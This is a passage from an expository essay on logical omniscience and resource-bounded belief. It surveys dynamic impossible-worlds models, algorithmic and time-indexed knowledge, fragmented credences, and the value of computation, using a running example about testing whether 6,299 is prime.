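| From not-not-p to p | 3 and 1 | 2 and 9 | knows p |
| From p and "if p then q" to q | 2 and 2 | 0 and 7 | knows q |
| From p and q to "p and q" | 2 and 2 | not enough time | stops |

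The agent knows both p and q and has plenty of memory left, but it doesn't have enough of another resource to infer "p and q". The resource amounts in this example are illustrative, and Solaki and colleagues leave psychologists to measure the real ones.

The model also describes what the agent believes while it is still reasoning. Taking in new information requires no effort. The agent comes to regard the worlds that fit the information as more plausible than the others, and it believes whatever is true in the most plausible worlds. In the restaurant example, a waiter has a vegan dish, a meat dish and a fish dish for three customers. He is sure that Jack, an animal rights activist, gets the vegan dish, and he expects John to have meat as usual. When he overhears that John ordered fish, he believes it at once. He has to make a slower inference, which takes effort, before he believes that Jill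 must have the meat.

Solaki and colleagues mean this as a standard for reasoners as well as a description of them: "Be rational until, ceteris paribus, you run out of cognitive steam". "Ceteris paribus" (other things being equal) allows for exceptions, such as someone crossing a busy street, who shouldn't spend any effort on logic.

### Degrees of belief

*Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* (Skipper and Bjerring) extends the dynamic model to credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1. A sentence's credence is again the total weight of the open worlds that contain it. When the agent reasons, it replaces each world with a member of that world's n-radius, as before, and the new world has the same weight as the old one.

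Suppose three impossible worlds are open to an agent. One with weight 0.7 contains "it is raining", one with weight 0.2 contains "it is snowing", and one with weight 0.1 contains neither. None of them contains "it is raining or snowing". The agent then has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0 in rain or snow, which breaks the laws of probability, because a statement can't be more probable than something that follows from it. In one step, the agent can infer "it is raining or snowing" from "it is raining" in the first world and from "it is snowing" in the second, and add it to both. Its credence in rain or snow then rises to 0.9.

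Skipper and Bjerring prove that if B follows from A within n steps and the agent's credence in A is x, then the agent can bring its credence in B to at least x in n steps of reasoning. In the example, the agent can therefore reach a credence of at least 0.7. The agent can also become certain of any logical truth that it can prove in n steps.

Skipper and Bjerring have to change the standard definition of the credence in A given B, which divides the credence in "A and B" by the credence in B. An impossible world may contain A and B separately without containing "A and B". Suppose the worlds that contain B have a total weight of 0.5, those that also contain A have a total weight of 0.4, and no world contains "A and B". The standard definition then gives 0. Skipper and Bjerring instead count the worlds that contain both sentences, which gives 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Bayes' theorem still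 holds under their definition.

In this model, partial work may not change the credence of the agent in the school. Suppose the agent starts with the same weights as before, which give it a credence of 0.114 that 6,299 is prime. When it finds that 2 leaves a remainder, it adds this result to the world in which 2 divides 6,299. That world now contains a contradiction but keeps its weight of one half. After five divisions, the agent's credence that 6,299 is prime is still 0.114, unless its rules allow it to infer anything from a contradiction. Solaki and colleagues remove a world when an inference exposes a contradiction in it. Adding this step to the model with credences, and scaling up the remaining weights, would give the earlier figure of about 55 per cent.

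Berto and Jago object that the dynamic approach describes what agents *can* infer but not what they *should*. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if people are obliged to do only what they can, the model at least shows which inferences they are not obliged to make. They don't want a formal theory to require more than that, because an agent that drew every conclusion within its reach would fill its mind with trivia, just as someone who gathered all the available evidence would collect a lot of useless information. This is a reasonable limit on the theory, but it leaves open which inferences an agent should make when it can take only five steps.

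### What an agent could believe and what it already believes

Soysal (2024), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, objects that agents in Bjerring and Skipper's dynamic model can acquire beliefs too late. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining, will say at once that the streets are wet if asked. In the model, she may come to believe this only after a step of reasoning. Soysal thinks she believed it all along, because people believe far more than they are thinking about at any moment.

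Soysal bases the argument on the function of beliefs. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and will say "yes" if asked whether there is any. If a belief is a disposition to act and answer in such ways, or explains one, then an agent that can act on some information after a trivial inference already believes that information.

Bjerring and Skipper can accept most of this. Their B covers what an agent has stored or derived so far, but they could define a wider sense of "believes" in which an agent believes q whenever ⟨n⟩Bq is true. The collapse argument would still fail. Their artificial agent, for example, can use modus ponens only once. If it has stored p₁, "if p₁ then p₂" and "if p₂ then p₃", then in the wider sense it believes p₂, which is one step away, but not p₃, which is two steps away.

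The narrower sense remains useful. Once this agent has derived p₂, it can reach p₃, which it couldn't do before, even though in the wider sense it believed p₂ the whole time. Soysal is probably right about how people use the word "believe", but a model with both senses can also describe what the agent gains by making the inference. This reply works only if the agent would find the steps when it needed them, and Soysal doubts that as well.

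### Short proofs that are hard to find

Soysal also objects that the length of a proof is a poor measure of effort. A person may answer a question at once because she remembers the answer, even though deriving it from her other beliefs would take hundreds of steps. Another answer may be only two steps away and still take her all afternoon to find.

The case of memory is easier to answer, because the dynamic model counts steps from everything the agent already believes. If someone learned Pythagoras's theorem at school and has forgotten the proof, the theorem still holds in all her open worlds, so she needs no steps to believe it. In this model remembering never takes effort, which is unrealistic, but a modeller could make it use up some of the agent's resources, as Solaki and colleagues do for inferences. Skipper and Bjerring say that they count steps only for simplicity, and that time or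 neural activity might serve as well.

Short proofs that are hard to find are a more serious problem. ⟨n⟩Bq requires only that some route to q exists, but the agent may have very many routes to choose from. An agent with 100 beliefs and a single rule, which joins any two beliefs with "and", has 10,000 possible first steps and about 100 million possible two-step sequences. Soysal points out that someone asked about the wet streets might try other inferences first, or never think of the right one. That person would then fail Bjerring and Skipper's own test for logical competence, which is whether the agent can answer immediately.

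One remedy is to count a rule as available only if the agent would apply it promptly when asked. Soysal grants that this might fix Solaki and colleagues' model, at least for single inferences. Step logic avoids the problem because its agents draw every conclusion they can at each step, but they accumulate an enormous number of useless beliefs as a result. If an agent must instead choose which inferences to draw, the modeller must also specify which ones it tries and in what order.

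Suppose five more pupils join the school, making 6,304. Equal teams are now possible, and one division by 2 shows this. An agent that tries the primes from 2 upwards finds this out on its first division. But 2 is the only prime up to 79 that divides 6,304, so an agent that starts at 79 and works down needs all 22 divisions. Both agents have the same beliefs and rules, and the shortest proof takes one division for both. If they had five seconds to answer, only the first could tell the planner that equal teams are possible.

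## Belief as what an agent can compute in time

Suppose one agent tries the primes from 2 upwards and another tries them from 79 downwards. The agents differ only in procedure, so a model that distinguishes them has to include the procedure. Several logicians and computer scientists have built such models by considering what the agent would answer if asked, rather than counting the steps in a proof.

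The logician Rohit Parikh proposed an early version of this view in the 1980s. Soysal, whose model derives from Parikh's, quotes his summary that "real knowledge is not a set but a behaviour". Behaviour takes time and effort to produce, whereas a set of sentences can be closed under logical consequence without anyone deriving those consequences.

### Knowledge as the answer "Yes"

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), gave the idea its standard form. In the possible-worlds model, the designer of a system ascribes knowledge to the agents, and nobody assumes that the agents compute it. But an agent that acts on its knowledge "has to be able to compute this knowledge". Halpern, Moses and Vardi therefore give the agent a *knowledge algorithm*, a procedure that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". If A is the algorithm, then

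Kp if and only if A(p) = "Yes".

The algorithm can also use the agent's local data, such as the stored number of pupils, and both the data and the algorithm may change over time. Belief is no longer closed under logical consequence, because the algorithm's answer to p does not constrain its answer to q, even if q follows from p.

Halpern and Pucella illustrate this with an eavesdropper on a network. Security researchers often assume an adversary who can split a joined message into its parts and decrypt a message if he has the key, but cannot break a code in any other way. Suppose he has intercepted a message m encrypted with key k, and another message that joins k to something else. His algorithm splits the second message, takes out k, decrypts the first and answers "Yes" when asked whether he has m. Without the second message he never gets a "Yes", although someone with unlimited computing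 power could try every key. Konolige's agents, which derive what they can from a stock of sentences with an incomplete set of rules, are another special case, but the algorithm does not have to use rules of inference.

An algorithm may also give wrong answers. Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm *sound* if it answers "Yes" to p only when p is true in every possible world that the agent's information leaves open, and "No" only when p is false in at least one of them. "No" to "it will rain on sports day" therefore means only that the agent has not ruled out a dry day. Answering "?" never makes an algorithm unsound. A perfect reasoner with the same information would know everything to which a sound algorithm answers "Yes". Halpern and colleagues treat the "Yes" answers of a sound algorithm as knowledge, and those of an algorithm that may be unsound as belief.

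Soundness prevents mistakes, but it doesn't make the agent competent, since an algorithm that answers "?" to everything is sound. The algorithm must also stop eventually, but soundness doesn't limit how long it takes. Trial division always stops, so an agent that can carry it out counts as knowing whether any given whole number is prime, even one with seven million digits. By the same standard, a chess program that can search every line of play already "knows" whether White can force a win.

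Soysal gives the example of a baseball outfielder who would need to sit down for three hours to calculate where the ball will land, and who clearly doesn't know this while the ball is in the air. Halpern and colleagues briefly discuss this problem and suggest requiring the algorithm to finish within a given unit of time, with longer computations spread over successive states.

### Putting a time on knowledge

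Duc (2001), in *Resource-Bounded Reasoning about Knowledge*, included time in the formulas. Kⁿp means that, if asked about p, the agent can reliably derive the answer "yes" within n units of time. K^∃p means that it can do so in some finite time.

Suppose the agent in the school now needs half a second for each division and negligible time to read the question and combine the results. The 22 divisions take 11 seconds. If we measure time in seconds, K¹¹("6,299 is prime") is true and K¹⁰("6,299 is prime") is false. K^∃("6,299 is prime") is also true, but the sports-day planner learns very little from that.

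The word "reliably" deals with the problem of short proofs that are hard to find. In a section of the thesis called *Why explicit knowledge is not enough*, Duc compares an agent that happens on the right method with a shooter who hits a target a kilometre away by accident. The shooter lacks the ability to make that shot because he could not count on doing it again. An agent with many procedures may likewise pick the quick one by luck, so Duc requires that it select a suitable procedure deterministically. The agent that starts at 79 therefore gets no credit for the fact that dividing 6,304 by 2 would have been enough.

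Time limits also matter to an agent that is planning or predicting. Someone who has an hour to finish a task and doesn't yet know how may still meet the deadline, if he can work out a plan and carry it out within the hour. If we know how hard a problem is and how fast a rival computes, we can estimate what she will not have worked out by the time she has to move.

Duc's agents are still idealised in one respect. As Soysal describes them, they try their special methods and then fall back on a general theorem prover, which can prove any theorem of their logic if it runs long enough. Two of the old laws therefore hold for K^∃, although neither determines what the agent can derive in three seconds. The agent can eventually derive every theorem, and if K^∃p and K^∃(p → q) hold, so does K^∃q.

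Soysal objects that people can know theorems they could never prove, an objection she also makes to counting steps. She also finds it slightly odd to have infinitely many kinds of knowledge, one for each n, when we ordinarily speak of only one.

### Soysal's model

Soysal returns to a single notion of belief by choosing a time threshold, ε, which is normally a few seconds. Her model also brings back worlds, starting from the permissive kind of impossible worlds, in which any set of sentences makes a world. It gives the agent a *local algorithm*, A_w, at each world w. The algorithm represents what the agent would answer if asked, including how it would choose a method. Ola might start a trial division if asked whether 55,579 is prime, but say "No" at once for any number ending in 4. Ten years earlier, she may have had no method for testing primes.

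A world is open to the agent at w exactly when it respects whatever the algorithm settles in time:

- every sentence to which A_w answers "Yes" within ε is true there;
- no sentence to which A_w answers "No" within ε is true there.

If the algorithm answers "?" or is too slow, the sentence may be true in some open worlds and not in others. Belief is still truth in all open worlds. It follows that at any possible world w,

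the agent believes p if and only if A_w answers "Yes" to p within ε.

If the algorithm answers "Yes" to p in time, then by definition p is true in every open world, so the agent believes p. The converse also holds. Any set of sentences makes a world, so there is a world where the true sentences are exactly those to which the algorithm answers "Yes" in time. This world is open because it includes every sentence that gets a "Yes" in time and, since the algorithm gives each sentence only one answer, none that gets a "No" in time. If the agent believes p, then p is true in every open world, including this one, so the algorithm answers "Yes" to p in time.

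For knowledge, Soysal also requires the algorithm to be *veridical* about p, meaning that its answer about p is correct at w. This is less demanding than soundness, because a mistake about one sentence doesn't prevent the agent from knowing others. Soysal recognises that veridicality is too weak by itself. An agent that says "Yes" whenever asked whether an odd number is prime would be right about 6,299, but only by guessing.

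A common remedy is to require that the agent would also be right in similar situations. That doesn't help if the question stays the same, since 6,299 is prime in every possible situation. Soysal mentions a version that also tests the method on similar propositions. The guesser fails that test on 6,303, which is divisible by 3.

### The school at two thresholds

Since belief now depends on running time, we can read the school agent's beliefs off a timetable.

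| Sentence | Time to answer "Yes" | Believed at 3 seconds | Believed at 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 does not divide 6,299 | 0.5 seconds | yes | yes |
| None of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 divides 6,299 | 3 seconds | yes | yes |
| None of the primes from 2 to 17 divides 6,299 | 3.5 seconds | no | yes |
| 6,299 is prime | 11 seconds | no | yes |

Soysal doesn't require the agent to have ever thought about any of these sentences. In her example, Ola knows that adding 2 to a number ending in 2 changes the final 2 to a 4, and uses this when she works out tips. She has never considered the number 19,822. If someone asks her whether 19,822 + 2 = 19,824, she applies her rule and says "Yes" immediately. Soysal concludes that Ola knew this before anyone asked, because she could already have acted on it. Checking this sum and checking whether 6,299 is prime both take some computation, and differ only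 in how much.

The two agents with different search orders now also have different beliefs. At a threshold of 3 seconds, the agent that starts at 2 believes that 6,304 is composite, and the agent that starts at 79 does not.

How the agent should use partial work is less clear. If the planner cuts the agent off after 3 seconds, it has done six divisions but still answers "?" about 6,299, as it would have after none. Soysal notes in passing that an algorithm could return numbers between 0 and 1 to represent degrees of belief, but her model has no rule for how six divisions that find no factor should change those numbers.

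### Why a conjunction may take longer than its parts

So far nothing stops the local algorithm from answering "?" to everything, so Soysal adds constraints for agents who are competent at logic. Some of these concern what the algorithm would eventually answer. A competent agent's algorithm would answer "Yes" to "p and q" exactly when it would answer "Yes" to p and "Yes" to q. It would answer "Yes" to not-p exactly when it would answer "No" to p, so the agent never believes both p and not-p. It would also eventually answer "Yes" to every tautology of some chosen system of logic, and would do so within the threshold for basic ones such as "if p then p".

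The constraint that matters most concerns timing. If the agent can say "Yes" to p within i units of time and to q within j, it can say "Yes" to "p and q" within

i + j + k

units, where k is small. The sum can exceed the threshold even when i and j do not. Suppose that one claim takes 2 seconds to check, another also takes 2 seconds, and joining them takes a tenth of a second. With a threshold of 3 seconds, the agent may believe each claim without believing both together. This sounds like a failure of competence, but the agent's only shortcoming is that it would answer about a second too late.

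Soysal also considers a constraint for the opposite direction, under which each part of a conjunction takes no longer than the whole. Anyone who believes "p and q" then believes p and believes q. She is less sure of this constraint because of a well-known psychological experiment in which people read a description of a woman called Linda that makes her sound like a feminist. They might agree that "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" faster than they would agree to one of its halves, because the whole seems more typical of her.

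If a modeller extends the constraints on eventual answers to a complete set of inference rules, the agent would eventually say "Yes" to every consequence of what it believes. That is tolerable if "eventually" has no time limit. But Soysal also suggests, following Parikh, that the algorithm could stop and return "?" after a very long time, such as several months. If "eventually" means "within those months", the constraints imply that the agent can reach every consequence in that time, however long the proof. A modeller who wants a cut-off would need to weaken the constraints.

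### The answer to the collapse argument

The collapse argument assumed that an agent believes whatever is easy to derive from its beliefs. This sounds very similar to Soysal's view that an agent believes whatever it can easily compute, but her answer to the argument depends on distinguishing the two.

The school shows how they differ. With a threshold of 3 seconds, the agent believes that none of the first six primes divides 6,299, which takes 3 seconds to check, and that 17 does not divide 6,299, which takes half a second. *Given* both results, it could combine them almost instantly. But the agent only has the ability to work them out. If someone asks without warning whether any of the first seven primes divides 6,299, computing the answer *outright* takes 3.5 seconds, which exceeds the threshold.

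The collapse argument measures each step from the agent's beliefs, which ignores the time needed to retrieve or compute those beliefs. Soysal measures from the moment the question is asked, so the time adds up along a proof and passes the threshold at some line. An agent can also fail to reach a conclusion because it never thinks of the premises. For example, when asked whether some friends can form equal teams, it may not connect the question with a number it has stored.

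The model therefore keeps much of the intuition that competent agents don't miss what is obvious. At a threshold of 3 seconds, the agent believes the results of all 22 divisions and can combine any two or three of them in time. It doesn't believe that 6,299 is prime, and if it works through the primes in order, we can say exactly where its beliefs stop. Jago held that nobody can identify such a point. Soysal replies that an agent may determinately know two things and determinately not know their conjunction, and the timing in this example supports her view.

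The agent's beliefs change if it stores its answers. Suppose the planner asks about the first six primes, then the next six, then six more, and then the last four. No answer takes more than 3 seconds. With all 22 results in memory, the agent can say at once that 6,299 is prime, so it now believes this. The work still took 11 seconds in total. Soysal's model describes the agent before and after this change, and she allows that the dynamic models could describe the transitions.

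### A threshold that moves

Soysal lets ε vary with the situation. Stalnaker had already observed that there is no natural line between easily accessible information and the rest, and that speakers may draw the line differently in different situations. Soysal agrees and adds that the stakes may matter. In a quiz that allows only a split second for each answer, an answer that requires even a short calculation could take too long to count as known.

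Suppose the planner, who needs an answer in 3 seconds, says that the agent doesn't know whether 6,299 is prime. A colleague who is drawing up next year's timetable can wait 15 seconds and says that it does know. On this view both can be right, although they are talking about the same agent at the same moment. (Fifteen seconds is more than Soysal usually has in mind, but nothing in the formal model excludes it.)

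People talk about knowledge in roughly this way, but neither report gives the number both speakers need, 11 seconds. Duc's formulas are a clumsier account of the word "know", but they are more useful for deciding whether to wait.

A threshold also means that an agent can gain beliefs by speeding up. If the school replaced its computer with one four times as fast, the 22 divisions would take 2.75 seconds, and the agent would believe at the 3-second threshold that 6,299 is prime, even though it had learned nothing about the number. This is strange if a belief is something the agent has taken in, but expected if a belief is a capacity to act on information, as Soysal holds, because the new computer can advise the planner in time.

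### How much the algorithm explains

A more serious worry is that the open worlds are redundant. Soysal defines them by the algorithm's answers, so they contain exactly the same information as a list of its quick "Yes" answers and a list of its quick "No" answers. The equivalence between belief and timely computation follows from how she defines the worlds.

The algorithm by itself doesn't rule out much either. Halpern and Pucella's result about lists and impossible worlds also applies to algorithms, so every finite set of known sentences has some algorithm that fits it. A modeller therefore has to "explain where the algorithm is coming from". Soysal's constraints narrow the choice by adding assumptions about the answers, but they don't explain what produces those answers.

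Halpern and Pucella had suggested a simpler combination, with a single open world where exactly the "Yes" sentences are true. Soysal keeps multiple worlds because she wants to preserve the picture of learning as ruling out worlds, which would be lost with only one. Oddly, in her version, if the agent can settle neither p nor not-p in time, some open world contains both. At 3 seconds, for example, there is an open world where 6,299 is prime and also not prime. Soysal thinks this may be harmless, because the agent can still reject the single sentence "6,299 is prime and 6,299 is not prime" if asked.

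Soysal also uses worlds to describe beliefs that an agent can't put into words. An experienced outfielder can run to the right place to catch a ball without being able to say where it will land. She therefore lets "Yes" stand for any behaviour that would tend to satisfy the agent's desires if p and its other beliefs were true. An agent that sends the pupils onto the field and starts counting off equal teams has, in this sense, answered "Yes" to the claim that equal teams are possible. If she used only possible worlds, this definition would again make belief closed under logical consequence. Including impossible worlds prevents this because logically equivalent sentences can then have different contents.

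An agent's algorithm best explains its beliefs when we have evidence about the algorithm besides the beliefs themselves. For example, we can time a computer's divisions and then predict which questions about a new number it will answer in 3 seconds, or we can write down the rules an eavesdropper uses. When nobody knows the algorithm, Halpern and Pucella recommend other models. If Alice wants to estimate whether Eve has decrypted a message but has no idea how Eve would do it, she can use an awareness model in which Eve is aware of the message in some worlds and not in others. We mostly don't know people's algorithms either. When a person misses a consequence, we can use Soysal's model to identify what kind of fact would explain it, but we can seldom use it to predict which consequences she will miss.

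### A budget for evidence instead of inference

Soysal's agent already has its information and uses resources to think. In *Knowledge on a Budget*, Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) develop a logic for agents that need resources to obtain information. Their formula Fₐp means that the agent can obtain evidence for p with resources a. These resources may be time, money, battery power or a security clearance, so they need not be numerical.

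One of their examples is a robot that explores a network of paths, each of which uses some of its battery. The robot learns something at each junction it visits, such as how many paths meet there. A piece of evidence is the set of possible worlds that fit what the robot has seen. If 3 units of battery are enough for evidence that p and 4 are enough for evidence that q, then 7 are enough for evidence that both hold. This resembles Soysal's rule for conjunctions, in that an agent may have enough resources for either of two things but not for both. In other cases, the amounts needed combine differently. To see both the first 5 digits of a stream and the first 8, an observer has to wait only for 8.

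Majer and colleagues also account for the resources needed to find objections. An agent has a justified belief in p, relative to budgets a and b, if it can use a to obtain evidence for p that is consistent with all the consistent evidence obtainable with b. When both budgets are tiny, an agent can be justified in accepting a claim that an inquiry with more resources would overturn. They suggest that this may describe how unsupported claims spread on social networks. Soysal's threshold limits how long an agent may take to reach an answer, but her model has no separate budget for challenging that answer.

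Inference, however, uses no resources in their logic. If p logically implies q, then any resources sufficient to get evidence for p are also sufficient to get evidence for q. Suppose nobody has recorded how many pupils the school has, and a teacher needs 20 minutes to count them. In that time she can get evidence that there are 6,299 pupils. No possible world has 6,299 pupils and equal teams, so the logic implies that in the same 20 minutes she can also get evidence that they can't form equal teams. It adds no time for the 22 divisions.

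Majer and colleagues allow that evidence for tautologies may require resources, and mention hard mathematical proofs as a reason. But their rules make every tautology require the same resources in a given situation, since each follows from any other. A tautology whose proof takes years therefore requires no more than "it is raining or it is not raining". Tautologies also never require more than any other statement, because resources that are enough to get evidence for an ordinary fact are enough to get evidence for every tautology. The logic can account for the teacher's 20 minutes of counting, but not for the 11 seconds of division that follow.

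## Beliefs divided by situation, and the decision to think first

An agent often has to act before it has finished reasoning, and the usual theory of rational action fails for any such agent. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show this with a story about John Watson. Professor Moriarty has set Watson a logic problem and will explode a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. Experienced logicians take hours to solve the problem, Watson has never thought about it, and noon is seconds away. Then Watson learns that Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. He can look at the note, which takes a little effort, or answer without looking.

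Surely it is rational for Watson to look at the note, but standard decision theory implies that it isn't. In that theory, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. Those credences must obey the laws of probability, which give every logical truth a credence of 1. The solution to Moriarty's problem is a logical truth, so Watson is certain of it from the start. Suppose that survival is worth 1,000 units to him and that looking reduces his utility by 1 unit. Answering at once then has an expected utility of 1,000 and looking has 999, so he should ignore the note. If he is really guessing among ten answers that seem equally likely to him, answering at once has an expected utility of only 100 and looking still has 999, so he should look.

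Elga and Rayo argue that, given Watson's limits, there is an ordinary sense in which looking is the smart thing to do, and that the standard theory can't express it. Their claim holds even if only a logically omniscient agent is fully rational, and Watson therefore ought to have known the answer.

### Why the credences can't simply be incoherent

The most obvious repair is to assign credences to sentences and let those credences break the laws of probability. Watson can then have a low credence in the solution, so it is rational for him to look at the note. But he could also be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which makes no sense for anyone who understands the word "and".

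Incoherent credences also make it unclear what an act is worth. Elga and Rayo give the example of someone who can press a piano key with the ring finger of her left hand, which is both the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. If her credences are incoherent, the act can have different expected utilities under the two descriptions, and we would need some reason to prefer one description.

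A better repair might be to require only that credences respect *obvious* entailments. A credence function q respects the entailment from A to B if q(A) ≤ q(B), as the laws of probability require. Now take a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, each of which obviously entails the next. If q respects every step, then

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

and therefore q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). But the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ may be far from obvious. If A₁ states the axioms of some theory and the agent is certain of it, the agent must also be certain of every theorem that such a chain can reach.

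This is the collapse argument stated in terms of credences. Skipper and Bjerring avoid the collapse by constraining how credences change as the agent reasons. Elga and Rayo instead drop the assumption that an agent has only one credence function at a time.

### A different set of credences for each situation

David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed this idea in the 1980s. Lewis used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. At first he didn't put these beliefs together. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes his explanation that his beliefs had broken into fragments and "different fragments came into action in different situations". Once he noticed the conflict, he concluded that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast-southwest.

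Beliefs can also be divided in this way when they don't conflict. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of reverse phone books, which list names by telephone number. Computer hackers prized them in the early 1980s. An ordinary phone book contains the same information, but to find the name for a number, you have to search page by page.

Human memory works similarly. Many people who can spell "dreamt" would leave a crossword entry blank if the clue were "six-letter English word ending in 'mt'". To describe such a person, Elga and Rayo use an *access table*, which lists the agent's credences separately for each kind of situation in which it might have to choose.

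| Choice condition | Credence that "dreamt" is an English word with this spelling |
|---|---|
| Working on the crossword, "dreamt" not in mind | low |
| Working on the crossword, "dreamt" in mind | high |

Each row has its own probability function over possible worlds, which obeys all the usual laws of probability. An agent should maximize expected utility according to the row for its current condition. Standard decision theory describes an agent whose table has only one row.

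In Elga and Rayo's view, an agent's beliefs depend on the whole table, so the low credence in the first row doesn't mean that the solver doubts that "dreamt" is a word. We can say that an agent believes something if the table predicts roughly what we would expect a person with that belief to do.

Philosopher Andy Egan raises two worries about access tables in *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021). One is that some pairing of situations with credences will fit whatever an agent does, so a table may only redescribe the agent's behaviour. Elga and Rayo answer that the situations should be broad enough to give a systematic description. One of their examples shows how a table can predict something new. Jack can't remember the name of the neighbour in apartment 23-H, but if someone mentions Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she lives there. A table that records this also predicts that he could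 deliver a letter addressed to her by name, but couldn't call her name through the door of 23-H.

Egan also worries that the choice rule evaluates an act only by the information the agent is using. A man who has forgotten that he promised to pick up his children from school may do what is best according to his current credences and still be at fault, because he should have had the promise in mind.

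### Being competent without being omniscient

Elga and Rayo follow Stalnaker in treating ignorance of logic as ignorance about sentences. This lets them model such ignorance with coherent probability functions over possible worlds, which may seem to require certainty about every logical truth. In some possible worlds, people use "and", "or" and "not" differently from us, so a row that leaves such worlds open can give a contradictory *sentence* some chance of being true.

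A logically competent agent needs information about how "and", "or" and "not" work, but it doesn't need all of this information at once. Elga and Rayo call a sentence *salient* if the agent is attending to it. They require the agent to be certain, in each condition, that these words behave normally when applied to the salient sentences. For example, if "it is sunny" and "it is windy" are both salient, the agent must be certain that "it is sunny and windy" is true exactly when both of them are. But if the salient sentences are "it is sunny" and "it is windy and raining", with the second taken as a unit, the agent doesn't have to respect the entailment from "it is windy and raining" to "it is raining", because it isn't attending to "it is raining" separately.

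This blocks the collapse argument. The agent respects each obvious step in some row, but no single row has to respect them all. If q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) holds in one row and q(A₂) ≤ q(A₃) in another, nothing follows about A₁ and A₃. Elga and Rayo apply this to the logician Gottlob Frege, who understood the system he had invented but didn't notice it was inconsistent. The inconsistency followed from one instance of an axiom, and Frege had not considered that instance until Bertrand Russell wrote to him about it.

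The requirement is still strict. In a poker example that Elga and Rayo credit to the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, a player wonders whether the next card from a full deck will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. She has the right credences in an ace (4/52), a heart (13/52) and the ace of hearts (1/52), so she must also have a credence of exactly 16/52 in "an ace or a heart", even though she has no time to do the sum. Egan says that everybody he knows, including some logically sophisticated people, would still fail the test for competence. He suggests grading competence by degree instead of pass or fail, which seems sensible because people differ so much in skill. Elga and Rayo expect a realistic account of what is obvious to be messy.

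### Moriarty's bet

In a second story, one of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means "it is sunny" and W means "it is windy":

((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The sentence is a contradiction. The first half is true exactly when it is sunny. The second half implies that it is windy but not both windy and sunny, so it can be true only when it is not sunny. But Watson can't see this at a glance, and at first he attends only to the whole sentence.

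When Watson thinks, he attends to new sentences, and more information about how they fit together becomes obvious to him. Elga and Rayo treat this as conditioning. Every row of his table rules out the worlds that conflict with the new information and scales up the credences of the rest. Watson might reason as follows:

1. He attends to S and to not-W, and becomes certain that "S and not-W" is true exactly when both of them are.
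2. He attends to "S and not-W" and to S, and sees that the first half of the sentence is true exactly when S is.
3. He works through the second half in the same way, and sees that it is true exactly when W is true and S is not.
4. He attends to both halves together. They can't both be true, so his credence in the whole sentence falls to 0, and he declines the bet.

Elga and Rayo use a simple model of Watson's credences before he starts, treating the truth values of sentences like independent tosses of a fair coin. If only the whole sentence is salient, his credence in it starts at 0.5 and stays there through the first three steps, because nothing he has learned yet connects the whole sentence with its two halves. It drops to 0 at the fourth step.

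Egan doubts that every row should change. If every row did, whatever Watson works out while considering the bet would then be available to him in every other situation. A change in his current row is enough to explain why he declines the bet, and Egan would treat the spread of an insight to other rows as a matter of degree. Elga and Rayo call their proposal a toy model and assume for simplicity that the agent has a perfect memory.

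### What the thinking is worth

In this theory, attending to a sentence is an act like any other, so we can work out whether Watson should think about the sentence by comparing the expected utility of doing so with that of betting or declining. Suppose his credence in the sentence is 0.3, and that thinking it through would certainly give him the answer but take £1 worth of his time.

| Option | Expected value |
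|---|---|
| Decline at once | £0 |
| Bet at once | 0.3 × £100 − £5 = £25 |
| Think first, then bet only if the sentence is true | 0.3 × £95 + 0.7 × £0 − £1 = £27.50 |

Thinking first is worth £2.50 more than betting at once. Watson believes there is a 70 per cent chance that the sentence is false, in which case thinking saves him the £5 stake. Thinking therefore saves him £3.50 on average and costs £1.

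The sentence can't be true, so anyone who knew this would value the bet at minus £5. Watson has to choose using his own credences, so he may choose badly. If his credence in the sentence were above 0.8, he would expect thinking to save him less than £1, so he should bet immediately, and he would lose. If it were below about 0.01, he should decline without thinking, because he would consider it too unlikely that thinking would show the bet was worth taking.

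The extra £2.50 is an example of what computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald call the *value of computation*, a central idea of their *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it as

VOC(c, b) = E[max E(U(a′) | b′) − max E(U(a) | b)] − cost(c).

Here b is the agent's current belief state, and b′ is its belief state after computation c. The first maximum is the expected utility of the act that will look best after the computation, and the second is the expected utility of the act that looks best now. The outer average is over the possible results of the computation. For Watson, the formula gives £28.50 − £25 − £1 = £2.50. An agent should perform the computation with the highest value, and stop thinking when no computation has a positive value.

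The idea predates Russell and Wefald's work. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), James Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good proposed it independently in 1968, and Good wanted to use it to control search in chess programs.

### Looking more than one step ahead

A single step of thought can be worthless by itself even if the whole train of thought is worth a lot. Suppose Watson's £1 of thinking consists of the four steps listed above, at 25p each, and his credence stays at 0.3 until the last one. After the first step he would still take the bet, so that step alone has a value of minus 25p. If he looked only one step ahead, he would take the bet without thinking and lose his £5.

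Hay and colleagues call this the myopic policy and find that it tends to stop too early, because changing an agent's mind often takes more than one computation. They also prove that the myopic policy never continues when the best policy would stop.

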